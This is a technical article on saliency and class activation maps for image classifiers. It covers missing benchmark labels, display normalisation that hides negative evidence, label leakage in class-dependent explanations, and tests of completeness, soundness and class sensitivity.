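| no | yes | no | false negative | no |

The benchmark is wrong in half of the rows. The bottle photograph belongs in the fifth row, where the object is absent and labeled absent, but the classifier predicts it. The boat photograph belongs in the third row if it contains a bus that the annotators missed. Both count as false positives on the benchmark.

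The seventh row is easy to overlook because the benchmark counts it as a success. Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.3% of POPE's "yes" answers were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. In one picture, someone carries a kite over the shoulder and the COCO label is "umbrella". A classifier that predicts "umbrella" for this picture is marked correct, but its saliency map for "umbrella" is for a class that is not in the image.

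### How often annotators leave objects out

The most recent audit, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), re-annotated four datasets, including VOC 2012 and the 5,000 validation images of COCO 2017. For each image and class, three annotators in turn placed a point on every object they could find, including doubtful ones. Two more drew or corrected a box around each point, and at least eleven voted on the class of the object in the box. The votes give each object a probability for every class, and an object counts if one class has a probability above one half.

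Experts then searched 600 pictures each from VOC and COCO to measure what the original annotators had missed. The original annotation lacked 18.6% of the objects in VOC and 13.1% in COCO. The new annotation still lacks 9.3% and 6.1%.

The changes differ a lot by class. The VOC figures below add up the training and validation pictures.

| Class | VOC 2012, original → new | COCO 2017, original → new |
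|---|---|---|
| chair | 2,906 → 3,333 (+15%) | 1,791 → 2,892 (+61%) |
| bottle | 1,482 → 1,611 (+9%) | 1,025 → 1,123 (+10%) |
| dining table | 747 → 867 (+16%) | 697 → 789 (+13%) |
| television | 826 → 798 (−3%) | 288 → 172 (−40%) |

These are net changes, so they also reflect objects that the new annotators rejected. In COCO as a whole, the count rose by 40%, much more than a miss rate of 13.1% would suggest. Crowds may explain part of the difference. COCO annotators could cover a group with a single annotation, whereas Penquitt and colleagues labelled each member. The experts may not have counted those members as missing.

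Most of the omitted objects are small or doubtful, and a large, clear object without a box is fairly rare. Counting only objects at least 40 pixels tall with a class probability of at least 80% reduces the number of missing boxes from 16,219 to 2,685 in COCO and from 3,654 to 761 in VOC.

However, a multi-label classifier doesn't need a box for every object. If a picture has six chairs and the annotators boxed four, the image-level label "chair" is still correct. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) gives apples and donuts without outlines as examples of gaps in COCO, and many such gaps are probably harmless for this reason.

 

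*Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) gives apples and donuts without outlines as examples of gaps in COCO, and many such gaps are probably harmless for this reason.

The labels that Neuhaus and Hein checked are closer to image-level ones, because each POPE question is only about whether an object is in the picture. Of POPE's "no" answers, which come from classes that COCO does not list for the picture, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. The figures were 0.3% and 1.3% for classes picked at random, 2.6% and 4.4% for the most frequent classes, and 2.2% and 7.3% for the classes that most often appear with the objects in the picture.

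A COCO picture with three labelled classes has 77 unlabelled ones, so even a rate of 0.3% gives about one omitted class for every four or five such pictures. This estimate is rough because 0.3% of POPE's 1,500 random questions is only four or five wrong answers.

Omissions are also much more common among a classifier's apparent false positives than among labels in general. Suppose that 260 of 10,000 pictures without a "chair" label, or 2.6%, show a chair. If the classifier finds 30% of these chairs and wrongly predicts a chair in 2% of the other pictures, the benchmark counts 78 + 195 = 273 false positives, more than a quarter of which are correct predictions. The 30% and the 2% are invented, but a real result from Penquitt and colleagues is consistent with this pattern. They ranked the apparent false positives of an object detector, Grounding DINO, by confidence. Above the cut-off that best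 balanced precision and recall, 37% in VOC and 38% in COCO corresponded to real label errors, including badly placed boxes as well as missing ones.

### What a missing label does during training

The same gaps in the labels occur in training pictures, where they change the classifier through the derivative of the loss, $(\sigma(z_c) - y_c)/K$. Suppose a chair is visible and its logit is 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.73. With the correct label, the derivative is $-0.27/K$ and training raises the logit, but if the label omits the chair, the derivative is $+0.73/K$ and training lowers it.

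The map falls with the logit. In a network with average pooling, the derivative for the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k^c} = \frac{\sigma(z_c) - y_c}{K}\,\bar f_k$$

where $\bar f_k$ is the mean of the feature map. The wrong label therefore takes the most weight from whichever patterns are strongest in the picture, including those that respond to the chair. (The Explainer has a similar problem, since its loss pushes down the mask of any class that the label omits.)

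Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap between Model Explanations in Partially Annotated Multi-label Classification*, tested how much missing labels in training change a classifier's maps. They trained two ResNet-50 classifiers on COCO, one with all the labels and one with partial labels, treating every unknown label as a "no". For classes that were in the test pictures, they compared the two classifiers' class activation maps by Spearman correlation, which depends only on the rank order of the values in each map. The correlations were mostly positive. As a control, they compared the maps from the classifier trained on all the labels with a blurred spot in the middle of the picture, and those correlations scattered around zero.

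The values changed far more than the ranking. The average of the highest 5% of each map fell sharply for classes in the picture and hardly changed for the others. The lowest 5% stayed about the same for both. So the second classifier still highlighted similar regions, but more faintly. If software rescales each map before display, the two classifiers' maps may look almost identical even though their probabilities differ greatly.

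Kim and colleagues explain the drop with the derivative above. At the same logit, a wrong "no" label changes the derivative by $1/K$ compared with the correct "yes", and these changes accumulate over many training steps. This explains the lower logits, but not why the ranking of the cells is preserved.

Their correction, BoostLU, multiplies the positive values of the map by a constant before averaging them into the logit:

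$$\text{BoostLU}(x) = \max(x, \alpha x), \qquad \alpha = 5$$

A map with cells at 2.0, 0.5, −1.0 and −1.5 has a mean of 0, which gives a probability of 0.50. BoostLU raises the two positive cells to 10 and 2.5 and leaves the negative ones unchanged, so the mean rises to 2.5 and the probability to 0.92. A map with no positive cells doesn't change. But BoostLU gives the same boost to a bright patch in the map of an absent class, such as one caused by something that only looks like a chair.

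In the main experiments, Kim and colleagues kept one positive label per training picture. They measured mean average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with a class above pictures without it. Applying BoostLU only at test time raised this score from 64.58 to 66.27 on COCO and from 86.10 to 87.31 on VOC 2012. Also using it in training helped less, because it strengthens the effect of wrong labels too. It worked best with LL-R, a method that ignores unlabelled classes with a suspiciously large loss. The combination reached 72.89 on COCO, compared with 70.70 for LL-R alone and 76.78 for training with all the labels.

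Another option is to fill the gaps with the classifier's own predictions, but *Category-wise Fine-Tuning* (2024) warns that these can also be wrong and keep misleading the training.

Ordinary COCO annotations are missing far fewer labels than the ones in these experiments, so the effect on a normally trained classifier is probably much smaller. It could still matter for a class such as "chair" if annotators regularly skip half-hidden chairs. Kim and colleagues removed labels from obvious objects as well as hidden ones, so their results don't show what happens when the missing labels are mainly for hidden objects.

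### A half-hidden chair

One of the COCO pictures whose labels Neuhaus and Hein corrected shows chairs partly hidden behind a tennis player. COCO's own labels for the picture do not include "chair". Suppose a classifier gives "chair" a probability of 70%, and the saliency map for that class outlines a backrest and one leg next to the player.

With a cut-off at 50%, the classifier predicts a chair, but the chair is labelled as absent, so the benchmark records a false positive. The loss for the class is 1.20; with the correct label it would be 0.36. If the classifier predicts "chair" for 100 pictures and 80 of them are labelled as containing one, its measured precision is 80%. If five of the other 20 contain unlabelled chairs, its real precision is 85%.

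This picture is not evidence of contextual bias. A classifier has contextual bias if its chair score depends on things that usually appear with chairs, and showing this requires a picture with those things but no chair. Here the chair is present and the saliency map highlights it. The classifier might have given "chair" 70% for the court alone, but this picture can't show that because it contains both the court and a chair.

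Gkartzonika, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2022), in *Learning visual explanations for DCNN-based image classifiers using an attention mechanism*, found similar cases among ImageNet's single-label pictures. Some contain both a screw and a screwdriver, or both a pier and a boathouse. When VGG-16 predicted the object that the label left out, the maps for the label and the prediction usually marked different regions. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. Gkartzonika and colleagues rightly separated them from the errors they attributed to bias.

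Many such pictures together can look like a bias. Annotators are more likely to miss a chair in a room full of furniture than on an empty beach, simply because there are more chairs to miss. Someone who counts false positives for "chair" might then find that they cluster in pictures with a dining table, and conclude that the classifier relies on tables. Neuhaus and Hein's figures make this a real risk, since wrong and ambiguous "no" answers together make up 9.5% for the usual companions of the labelled objects and 1.6% for classes picked at random. (Part of the difference comes from common classes, for which the total is 7.0%.)

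The remedy is to have people look at the pictures, but the way they are asked can affect their answers. Penquitt and colleagues compared votes on the same objects with and without a suggested class. The suggestion raised the share of votes for that class by 7.0 percentage points in VOC and by 16.8 points for COCO's kitchen objects, which include bottles. A person who sees a bright patch under the heading "bottle" receives the same kind of suggestion. It is safer to show the region in the original picture, without the map, and ask what is there.

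## Why a bright map can go with a low probability

If a photograph contains no bottle, a classifier may correctly give "bottle" a probability below 5%, yet the class activation map for "bottle" can have a patch as bright as any in the map for an object that is in the picture. The usual way of displaying these maps removes most of the difference between them.

### From the map to the logit

With average pooling, the logit of class $c$ is a weighted sum of the feature maps' means over the $N$ cells of the grid, plus a bias $b_c$, a constant that the classifier learned for the class. Swapping the order of the two sums gives

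$$z_c = \sum_k w_k^c\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)\Big) + b_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y) + b_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y) + b_c$$

The logit is the mean of the class's unrescaled map plus the bias. Zhou and colleagues used the sum of the map instead of the mean and set the bias to zero because the bias had little or no effect on accuracy. *Beyond Discriminative Regions* (2023) includes both the mean and the bias in the score. Choosing the sum or the mean makes no real difference, since the weights can absorb the factor $N$. The bias matters more for absent classes, because it is the logit of a picture with no evidence for or against the class. For example, a bias of −1 gives such a picture a probability of 27%.

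Take a grid of only four cells and two classes, both with a bias of −1. The picture shows a person and no bottle.

| Class | Map values | Mean | Logit | Probability | Displayed map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bottle (absent) | 4, −4, −4, −4 | −2 | −3 | 4.7% | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| person (present) | 12, 4, −2, −2 | 3 | 2 | 88% | 1, 0.33, 0, 0 |

One cell is evidence for a bottle and three are evidence against it, so the classifier gives the class a low probability. Even so, both displayed maps peak at 1.

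On a real grid, a bright patch adds even less to the logit. In a 14 by 14 map, ten cells with a value of 10 add 0.51. If the other 186 cells each have a value of −0.5, they subtract 0.47 and almost cancel the patch, although each is only a twentieth as strong.

### What the display removes

The last column of the table follows the usual recipe, as Chen and colleagues give it:

$$D_c(x,y) = \frac{\max(0,\,M_c(x,y))}{\max_{x',y'} \max(0,\,M_c(x',y'))}$$

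The numerator sets negative values to zero, and the division makes the brightest cell equal to 1. Chen and colleagues compute these maps only for classes that appear in the picture, because they want to outline the objects. For an absent class, the same calculation discards the evidence that kept the probability low.

To see how much it discards, write $s$ for the highest value of the original map, $\bar d$ for the mean of the displayed map, and $q$ for the total size of the negative values divided by the number of cells. Then

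$$z_c = s\,\bar d - q + b_c$$

For the bottle this is 4 × 0.25 − 3 − 1 = −3. A viewer can see $\bar d$ but not the other three numbers. If the displayed map has at least one black cell, then for any logit, some choice of $s$ and $q$ produces it. For example, the displayed map 1, 0, 0, 0 could come from the values 12, 0, 0, 0, which give the same 88% as for the person, or from 12, −12, −12, −12, which give 0.09%.

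Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, point out a further problem for softmax classifiers. Adding the same constant to the maps of all classes changes the displayed maps but leaves every probability the same. With a sigmoid, the probabilities would change too, unless each class's bias changed by the opposite amount. If all four bottle values rise by 5 and the bias falls to −6, the logit is still −3, but the displayed map becomes 1, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11. If the values instead fall by 5 and the bias rises to 4, the logit is the same but the displayed map is blank. A feature map with nearly the same value everywhere makes such a shift possible in a real network, because its weight works like a second bias. Whether the map of an absent class is blank therefore depends partly on how training happened to divide the score between the map and the bias.

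Some software uses min-max normalisation, which subtracts the lowest value before dividing by the range:

$$D_c(x,y) = \frac{M_c(x,y) - \min M_c}{\max M_c - \min M_c}$$

Rescaling a map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1 puts one cell at full brightness even if every value counts against the class. For example, the values −1, −9, −9, −9 become 1, 0, 0, 0.

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) studied how min-max scaling affects maps of objects that are in the picture, in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. The lowest value of a map is usually negative, while the highest may be very small or very large. In a map that runs from −0.1 to 0.4, min-max scaling gives a cell with a value of zero a brightness of 0.2. If a single outlier lowers the minimum to −2, the same cell gets 0.83. They found that in photographs of birds, one such outlier could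 brighten almost the whole picture, so that the box meant to outline the bird covered everything.

Their remedy subtracts a low percentile of the map instead of its minimum. On the bird photographs, this raised the localisation score of ordinary CAMs, averaged over three networks, from 61.1 to 64.3. Simply dividing by the maximum scored 62.4 there, but it did best on OpenImages, a more varied collection. These differences come from the rescaling alone, since the underlying maps were the same. But the tests measure how well a map outlines an object that is in the image. The remedy doesn't help with absent classes, because it still gives every map a peak of 1.

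### A display that keeps the difference

A better display would show negative values in a second colour and use one scale for all classes. On a scale from −12 to 12, the bottle's first cell would appear at a third of full strength, next to three cells of the opposite colour. The person's first cell would appear at full strength. A viewer would see that the evidence for a bottle is weak and that most of the picture counts against it.

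Comparing maps between pictures also requires a fixed scale. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) fixes the scale for maps of visual concepts by setting bounds for each concept instead of each picture. It then measures the average brightness of a map on pictures where the concept, here an artificial tag, is absent. Of the three kinds of bounds it compares, those based on the maximum of each map gave the lowest brightness. Evaluations of class maps could use the same measurement, because a test on pictures with the object can't detect maps that are bright everywhere.

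Gradient maps allow a similar separation. *A matter of attitude* (2023) draws one map of the pixels that would raise a class's score if they became brighter and another of those that would lower it. It also marks "active" pixels, which would raise this class's score more than any other class's. However, gradients describe the effect of small changes to the picture, and their values don't add up to the logit.

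The simplest addition to a map is a number printed beside it. Zhou and colleagues printed the score of each predicted class above its map in their "dome" example, and Stalder and colleagues printed the probability and the average mask activation with each mask. For a CAM, one could also print the three parts of the logit, which come from the positive cells, the negative cells and the bias. These would be +1, −3 and −1 for the bottle, and +4, −1 and −1 for the person. For a network such as VGG-16, the parts of a Grad-CAM map don't add up to the logit, so one would print just the probability.

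*Keep CALM* builds the link into the classifier itself. Its method treats the location $\ell$ of the evidence as an unknown, and the map shows the joint probability $p(c,\ell \mid x)$ of class and location. The probability of the class is then

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{\ell} p(c,\ell \mid x)$$

so the map of a class with a probability of 4.7% adds up to 0.047. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a loss in classification accuracy. The method also requires training a new classifier, and its classes share a total probability of one, so it doesn't apply directly to a multi-label model. Even here, a display that stretched each map to its own maximum would hide the difference again.

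Rescaling can't explain the bottle mask in Stalder and colleagues' photograph, because its average activation comes from the mask's actual values.

### Searching for the most favourable region

Methods that search for a mask, such as extremal perturbations, can produce the same mismatch without any rescaling. If the class is absent, the search still returns the highest-scoring region it can find, and that region can score far higher than the whole picture.

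In the four-cell example, a search for the best single cell to keep visible picks the first one. If a hidden cell contributes nothing to the logit and hiding it doesn't change the others, the values become 4, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 1 and the logit is 0, so the probability of "bottle" rises from 4.7% to 50%. The mask has hidden the three cells that counted against a bottle, so someone who sees only the visible cell and its score would think the classifier was undecided.

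Negative evidence disappears from a CAM when the map is displayed, and from a search when the region is chosen. Printing 50% beside the mask would be even more misleading unless the 4.7% for the whole picture were printed next to it.

### Class-dependent explanations and label leakage

*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) analyses this problem for explanation methods in general. It calls a method class-dependent if the scores $e(x,c)$ that the method assigns to the features of an input $x$, such as pixels or words, differ between at least two classes $c$. Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP are all class-dependent. LIME and SHAP are widely used methods that estimate each feature's effect by removing features in many combinations. A class-independent method computes its scores $e(x)$ from the input alone.

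Their example is a hospital discharge summary that contains the phrase "pt denies chest pain". Given the whole text, the patient's probability of readmission may be only 55%. If the explanation leaves out "denies", the probability given the remaining words may be 80%. Both numbers are illustrative rather than measured. The explanation keeps words that raise the probability and drops one that lowers it, just as the search above kept one cell and hid three.

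Jethani and colleagues prove three lemmas about such explanations. Here $F(y \mid x)$ is the true probability of label $y$ given the input, and $x_{\text{top}}$ denotes the features with the highest scores.

The first lemma concerns an explanation for the true label. There are data and a class-dependent method for which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x_{\text{top}(e(x,y))})\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x)\big]$$

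Jethani and colleagues use the term "label leakage" for cases where a few selected features predict the label better on average than all the features together. This should be impossible if the features are chosen from the input alone, since part of the input can't contain more information than the whole. The extra information comes from the label, which the method used to choose the features.

Their proof uses a label that can be 0 or 1 and two features. The first feature, $x_1$, is a random number between 0 and 1, the second is always ½, and the probability of a 1 is the average of the two. If $x_1$ is 0.1, that probability is 30%. If the label turns out to be 1, the method shows only the second feature, which is uninformative because it never changes, and the probability of a 1 given that feature alone is 50%. If the label is 0, the method shows $x_1$, and the probability of a 0 stays at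 70%. When $x_1$ is large, the method instead shows $x_1$ for a 1 and the second feature for a 0. The true label's probability given the feature shown is therefore never lower than its probability given both features, and is sometimes higher.

According to the second lemma, no class-independent method can beat the full input in this way, whatever the data. Such a method computes its selection from $x$ alone, and processing $x$ cannot add information about the label.

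In practice, people often explain the predicted class $\hat y$ instead of the true one. Since the prediction depends only on $x$, the second lemma applies and there is no leakage on average. But the third lemma shows that a single explanation can still exaggerate. For some method and some inputs,

$$F(\hat y \mid x_{\text{top}(e(x,\hat y))}) > F(\hat y \mid x)$$

In the example that proves it, the predicted class has a probability of 50% given both features and 75% given only the feature that the method shows. Other inputs offset this increase. For one of them, the probability falls from 100% to 75%.

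A bottle map for a picture without a bottle fits neither setting exactly, because the user picks the class "bottle", which is not a true label and usually not a prediction either. The method can still favour that class by omitting the evidence against it. Jethani and colleagues defend class-dependent methods for one purpose, which is finding out what raises or lowers the probability of a fixed class across all inputs. They leave open how best to evaluate such explanations. They also advise anyone who reads an explanation for one class to look at those for all the others, but admit that this may be an unrealistic amount of work.

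### Explanations that preserve the probabilities

Their alternative is a distribution-aware method. It is class-independent, and it prefers features that keep the probabilities of all labels close to what they were for the full input. One measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The ideal method, averaged over selections of $n$ percent of the features, is

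$$e^* = \underset{e}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{n}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(y \mid x)\,\|\,F(y \mid x_{\text{top}_n(e(x))})\big)\Big]$$

Jethani and colleagues introduce two practical versions, SHAP-KL and its faster variant, FastSHAP-KL. Both give each feature a Shapley value, which is its average contribution when added to different combinations of the other features. Here, a feature's contribution is how much closer it brings the probabilities to those for the full input.

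Applying this idea to the bottle alone, as a yes-or-no question, would give a different map. With all four cells, the probability is 4.7%. Keeping only the first cell gives 50% and a divergence of about 0.50, while keeping only one of the other cells gives 12% and a divergence of 0.03. A distribution-aware map of one cell would therefore mark a cell that counts against a bottle. The procedure in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, which looks for the smallest region that reproduces the original score, would keep two of the negative cells, because together they also give exactly 4.7%.

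Either map would reflect the classifier's low probability better than the usual bottle map does. But neither would show the most bottle-like thing in the picture, which is often what someone investigating a possible bias wants to know. A class-dependent map is suitable for that question, as long as nobody reads its brightness as the strength of the classifier's prediction.

### Tests on heart recordings, retinas and discharge summaries

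Jethani and colleagues tested seven class-dependent and three distribution-aware methods on three medical tasks. The first was detecting a conduction fault called right bundle branch block in PTB-XL, a dataset of 21,430 ten-second heart recordings. The second was grading diabetic eye disease on five levels in EyePACs, a dataset of 88,702 retinal photographs. The third was predicting readmission within 30 days from 5,926 discharge summaries in the hospital database MIMIC-IV. In all three tasks, each input has exactly one label.

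For each method, they kept the highest-scoring features, increasing the number from none to all, and measured the log-likelihood of the true label at each step. They used a second classifier for this, trained on inputs with random parts missing so that incomplete inputs were not unusual for it. The area under the resulting curve (iAUC) is an average log-likelihood, so values closer to zero are better.

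When the methods explained the true label, many of the class-dependent ones did better with some of the features than with all, on all three datasets. Label leakage produces this pattern, but so could an imperfect second classifier that happened to predict better from fewer features. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL provide a check because they cannot leak on average. Each rose slightly above the full-input level on one dataset, but much less than the class-dependent methods did, so Jethani and colleagues conclude that leakage was the main cause.

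When the class-dependent methods explained the predicted class instead, the results were closer:

| Method | Heart recordings | Retinas | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP-KL (distribution-aware) | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| SHAP-KL (distribution-aware) | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| REAL-X (distribution-aware) | −0.068 | −1.879 | – |
| Grad-CAM (class-dependent) | −0.069 | −1.988 | – |
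| Integrated Gradients (class-dependent) | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| LIME (class-dependent) | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |

A distribution-aware method came first on the recordings and the retinas, but its lead over Grad-CAM on the recordings was only 0.001. On the discharge summaries, LIME and a variant of SHAP scored slightly higher than SHAP-KL, with overlapping confidence intervals. The retina results also call for some caution, because guessing 20% for each of the five grades, which were equally common in the test set, would score −1.609, better than Grad-CAM or REAL-X. The second classifier probably learned that most retinas are healthy and predicted accordingly when its input contained little evidence.

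So the experiments give good evidence of leakage when a method explains the true label, but much weaker evidence that distribution-aware methods are better in ordinary use. They did not include a multi-label classifier or a map for a class chosen because it was absent from the image.

### Completeness and soundness

Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, come closer to absent classes, because their tests require a map for every label. They borrow two terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove a false one. Applied to saliency, a complete method finds a region that supports a label when the classifier gives that label a high probability. A sound method doesn't find a region that makes a label look likely when its probability is low. (In other work on saliency, "completeness"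 means that a map adds up to the classifier's output, which is a different requirement.)

The definitions need a number for how strongly a map $m$ supports label $a$. Gupta and colleagues keep the highest-ranked pixels, turn the rest grey, and record the probability of $a$. They average this over all numbers of pixels, from one to the full picture, and call the result $g(x,a,m)$. If $f(x,a)$ is the probability on the full picture, the map is $\alpha$-complete and $\beta$-sound when

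$$g(x,a,m) \geq \alpha\, f(x,a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x,a,m) \leq \frac{1}{\beta}\, f(x,a)$$

Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are at most 1, and the closer to 1 they are, the more closely the support follows the probability. The corresponding scores for one label are

$$\alpha(x,a) = \min\Big\{\frac{\max\{g,\varepsilon_1\}}{f},\,1\Big\}, \qquad \beta(x,a) = \min\Big\{\frac{\max\{f,\varepsilon_2\}}{g},\,1\Big\}$$

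The thresholds $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ keep tiny probabilities from dominating. A method's overall score uses the worst label for each picture, averaged over pictures.

In one photograph, the classifier gives "desk" a probability of 67% and "desktop computer" 13%. Gupta and colleagues compare two versions of their mask search, which differ only in how strongly they favour smooth masks. For "desk", the support is 0.65 with the stronger setting and 0.70 with the weaker one, so both are nearly or fully complete. For "desktop computer", the support is 0.15 with the stronger setting, and the soundness is 0.89. With the weaker setting, the support is 0.29, more than twice the label's probability, and the soundness is 0.44.

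Two small pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, are closer to the case of a class that isn't in the image. The classifier gives the correct labels, ship and bird, a probability of at least 99%, and gives "cat" for the ship and "frog" for the bird at most 0.001%. Masks made for these wrong labels still reach a support of about 0.18 for "cat" and 0.71 for "frog". Such a frog mask is very weak evidence of how the classifier judges the full picture. Gupta and colleagues explain that the position of the grey pixels can also carry a signal, so the mask may create part of a frog instead of finding one.

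Their search tries to avoid this by filling the hidden area with a random training picture, which makes it harder for the visible part to reach a high score. They combined this with a penalty on rough masks and with masks drawn on a coarser grid. The results below are for 1,000 pictures from Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet:

| Method | Worst-case completeness | Worst-case soundness |
|---|---|---|
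| Gupta and colleagues, standard version | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| same, without the coarser grid | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| same, with a weaker smoothness penalty | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| same, with grey filling | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| random map | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Smoothness and a coarse grid therefore reduce completeness only slightly and improve soundness a lot. Researchers had mostly justified both as ways to make masks look natural, so the gain in soundness is a new reason to use them. Gupta and colleagues explain the effect with a linear classifier, in which one can support either label by picking only the features that favour it. If the features are in random order and the selection must be a single unbroken stretch of limited length, then with high probability some stretch supports the correct label and none supports the wrong one.

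The soundness scores are only useful together with completeness, preferably including completeness for the less likely labels. A random map gets 0.69, more than some serious methods, because it doesn't highlight good evidence for any label. A method can also score well by returning the same mask for every label, as a competing network by Phang and colleagues does.

The probability also depends on what fills the hidden area. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, the average probability for ten masked pictures was 0.93 when a blurred copy filled the hidden area and 0.68 when plain grey filled it. The masks had been fitted using the blurred copy. A support of 0.3 for an absent class may therefore depend as much on the grey as on the visible region.

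### Soundness when several labels can be right

Gupta and colleagues limit their definitions to classifiers that choose one label and call the extension to several labels an open question, which it still seems to be. One could simply insert a sigmoid probability for each class into the formulas, but the worked example shows what goes wrong.

Rank the four cells of the bottle map from highest to lowest, keep one, two, three and then all of them, and compare this with a wrong map that puts the first cell last:

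| Cells kept | Correct ranking | Wrong ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 27% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 12% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| average (support) | 23% | 5.8% |
| soundness | 0.20 | 0.82 |

A low soundness score means that the visible fragment gives a false idea of the probability for the full picture. It is not a reason to reject the location a map highlights, because the correct map, which ranks the most bottle-like cell first, gets a much lower score than the wrong one.

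Absent classes would also dominate the overall score. A VOC-2007 picture with one object has nineteen absent classes, and the worst label would nearly always be one of them. The result would then depend heavily on $\varepsilon_2$. Gupta and colleagues use 0.001 in their main experiments and 0.1 in some on CIFAR-10. For the frog mask, these choices give a soundness of 0.0014 and 0.14. Multi-label classifiers add another difficulty because they may give a mostly hidden picture a fairly high score for every class, as Stalder and colleagues noticed with a black picture. Even a random mask would then look unsound. Subtracting the score of the empty picture might help, but this would need testing.

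Sigmoid probabilities do remove one ambiguity. If a softmax classifier gives "zebra" a low probability in a picture with an elephant and a zebra, the reason may be only that "elephant" has most of the total probability. A fragment that shows only the zebra should then raise the probability of "zebra", and the soundness score would wrongly count this against the map. Sigmoid probabilities don't share a fixed total, so if a fragment raises the probability of "bottle" well above its value for the full picture, either the hidden part contained evidence against a bottle or the masking itself added evidence for one.

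Later work has mostly dealt with a different form of leakage, in which the shape of a selection reveals the label. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, derive conditions that rule out leakage, show that existing selection methods do not meet them, and propose one that does. *Hide&Seek* (2026) finds a further case in methods that train the selecting and predicting networks together. Because Stalder and colleagues' classifier is frozen, it cannot learn to infer labels from the shapes of masks, but the frog mask shows that a frozen classifier may still respond to those shapes.

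## Maps that barely change with the class asked about

Suppose the bottle map for a photograph highlights a person's arm, and the map for "horse" highlights the same arm. The highlight is then no evidence about bottles, because the method would have marked the arm for any class. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) uses the term class sensitivity for a saliency method's ability to distinguish between competing labels on the same picture. Class sensitivity is a matter of degree, because even a class-dependent method may produce maps that differ too little to see.

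A saliency method can lack class sensitivity and still look good in most tests. If it always marks the most conspicuous object, its map for "dog" will be correct in a photograph of a single dog. The fault becomes visible only when someone requests a map for a second class, and most clearly when that class is absent from the image.

### Nearly the same map for two names

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what the classifier has learned. Their model parameter randomisation test compares a map from the trained network with one from the same network with random weights. The untrained network cannot tell a bottle from a horse, so if the two maps look alike, neither depends on what the classifier learned about bottles in training. Guided Backprop traces a class's score back to the pixels. Its maps and those of its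 variants barely changed in this test, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without any classifier. A companion test uses a network trained on scrambled labels.

As Williamson and colleagues point out, these tests compare networks rather than classes. A method that fails them is useless for an absent class, but one that passes may still ignore the class. For example, a map that sums all the feature maps would change with the weights but be the same for every class.

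*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) gives a more direct example, with two nearly identical maps, one for a husky and one for a flute. Huskies and flutes look nothing alike, so a shared visual feature is an unlikely explanation. But one pair of maps can't show how common the problem is.

Gupta and colleagues found the same fault in masks from a network by Phang and colleagues. In photographs with both elephants and zebras, the network produced identical masks for "elephant" and "zebra", each covering both animals, whereas Gupta and colleagues' own method produced a separate mask for each. The same thing happened with ImageNet pictures that have two correct labels. Each of these masks looks acceptable on its own because it contains the named animal. For an absent class such as "bottle", the network would probably still produce a mask covering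 the elephants and zebras.

### Masking a picture with the map of another class

*What You See is What You Classify* includes a larger test, which masks pictures of one class with the map of another and classifies them again. Stalder and colleagues chose five VOC-2007 classes: cat, dog, person, car and bottle. Cats and dogs often appear in similar settings, people appear with almost everything and often sit in cars, and bottles are hard for the classifier to detect. They masked every test picture containing one of these classes with each of the five maps in turn and recorded the probability VGG-16 still gave the pictured class. They applied nine cutoffs, from 0.1 to 0.9, to each map and averaged the results.

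Stalder and colleagues compared four methods but left out extremal perturbations because it was too slow. RTIS is an adapted form of Dabkowski and Gal's method. Stalder and colleagues couldn't use the original network for several classes at once, so they trained the Explainer's architecture with Dabkowski and Gal's loss.

The table gives the mean probability of the pictured class in percent. A dagger marks the mask made for that class.

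| Method | Pictured class | Unmasked | Bottle mask | Car mask | Cat mask | Dog mask | Person mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | bottle | 20.57 | 15.29† | 4.91 | 4.82 | 4.82 | 2.72 |
| Explainer | car | 70.52 | 6.71 | 62.92† | 6.67 | 6.66 | 7.11 |
| Explainer | cat | 72.78 | 6.09 | 6.18 | 60.55† | 6.33 | 5.74 |
| Explainer | dog | 58.00 | 4.67 | 4.70 | 5.93 | 57.60† | 4.58 |
| Explainer | person | 69.37 | 8.90 | 6.18 | 5.83 | 6.57 | 71.01† |
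| Grad-CAM | bottle | 20.57 | 16.10† | 5.24 | 4.85 | 4.76 | 3.61 |
| Grad-CAM | car | 70.52 | 6.93 | 50.19† | 6.65 | 6.53 | 8.92 |
| Grad-CAM | cat | 72.78 | 6.17 | 6.39 | 43.74† | 8.99 | 5.85 |
| Grad-CAM | dog | 58.00 | 4.46 | 4.39 | 8.23 | 41.88† | 4.38 |
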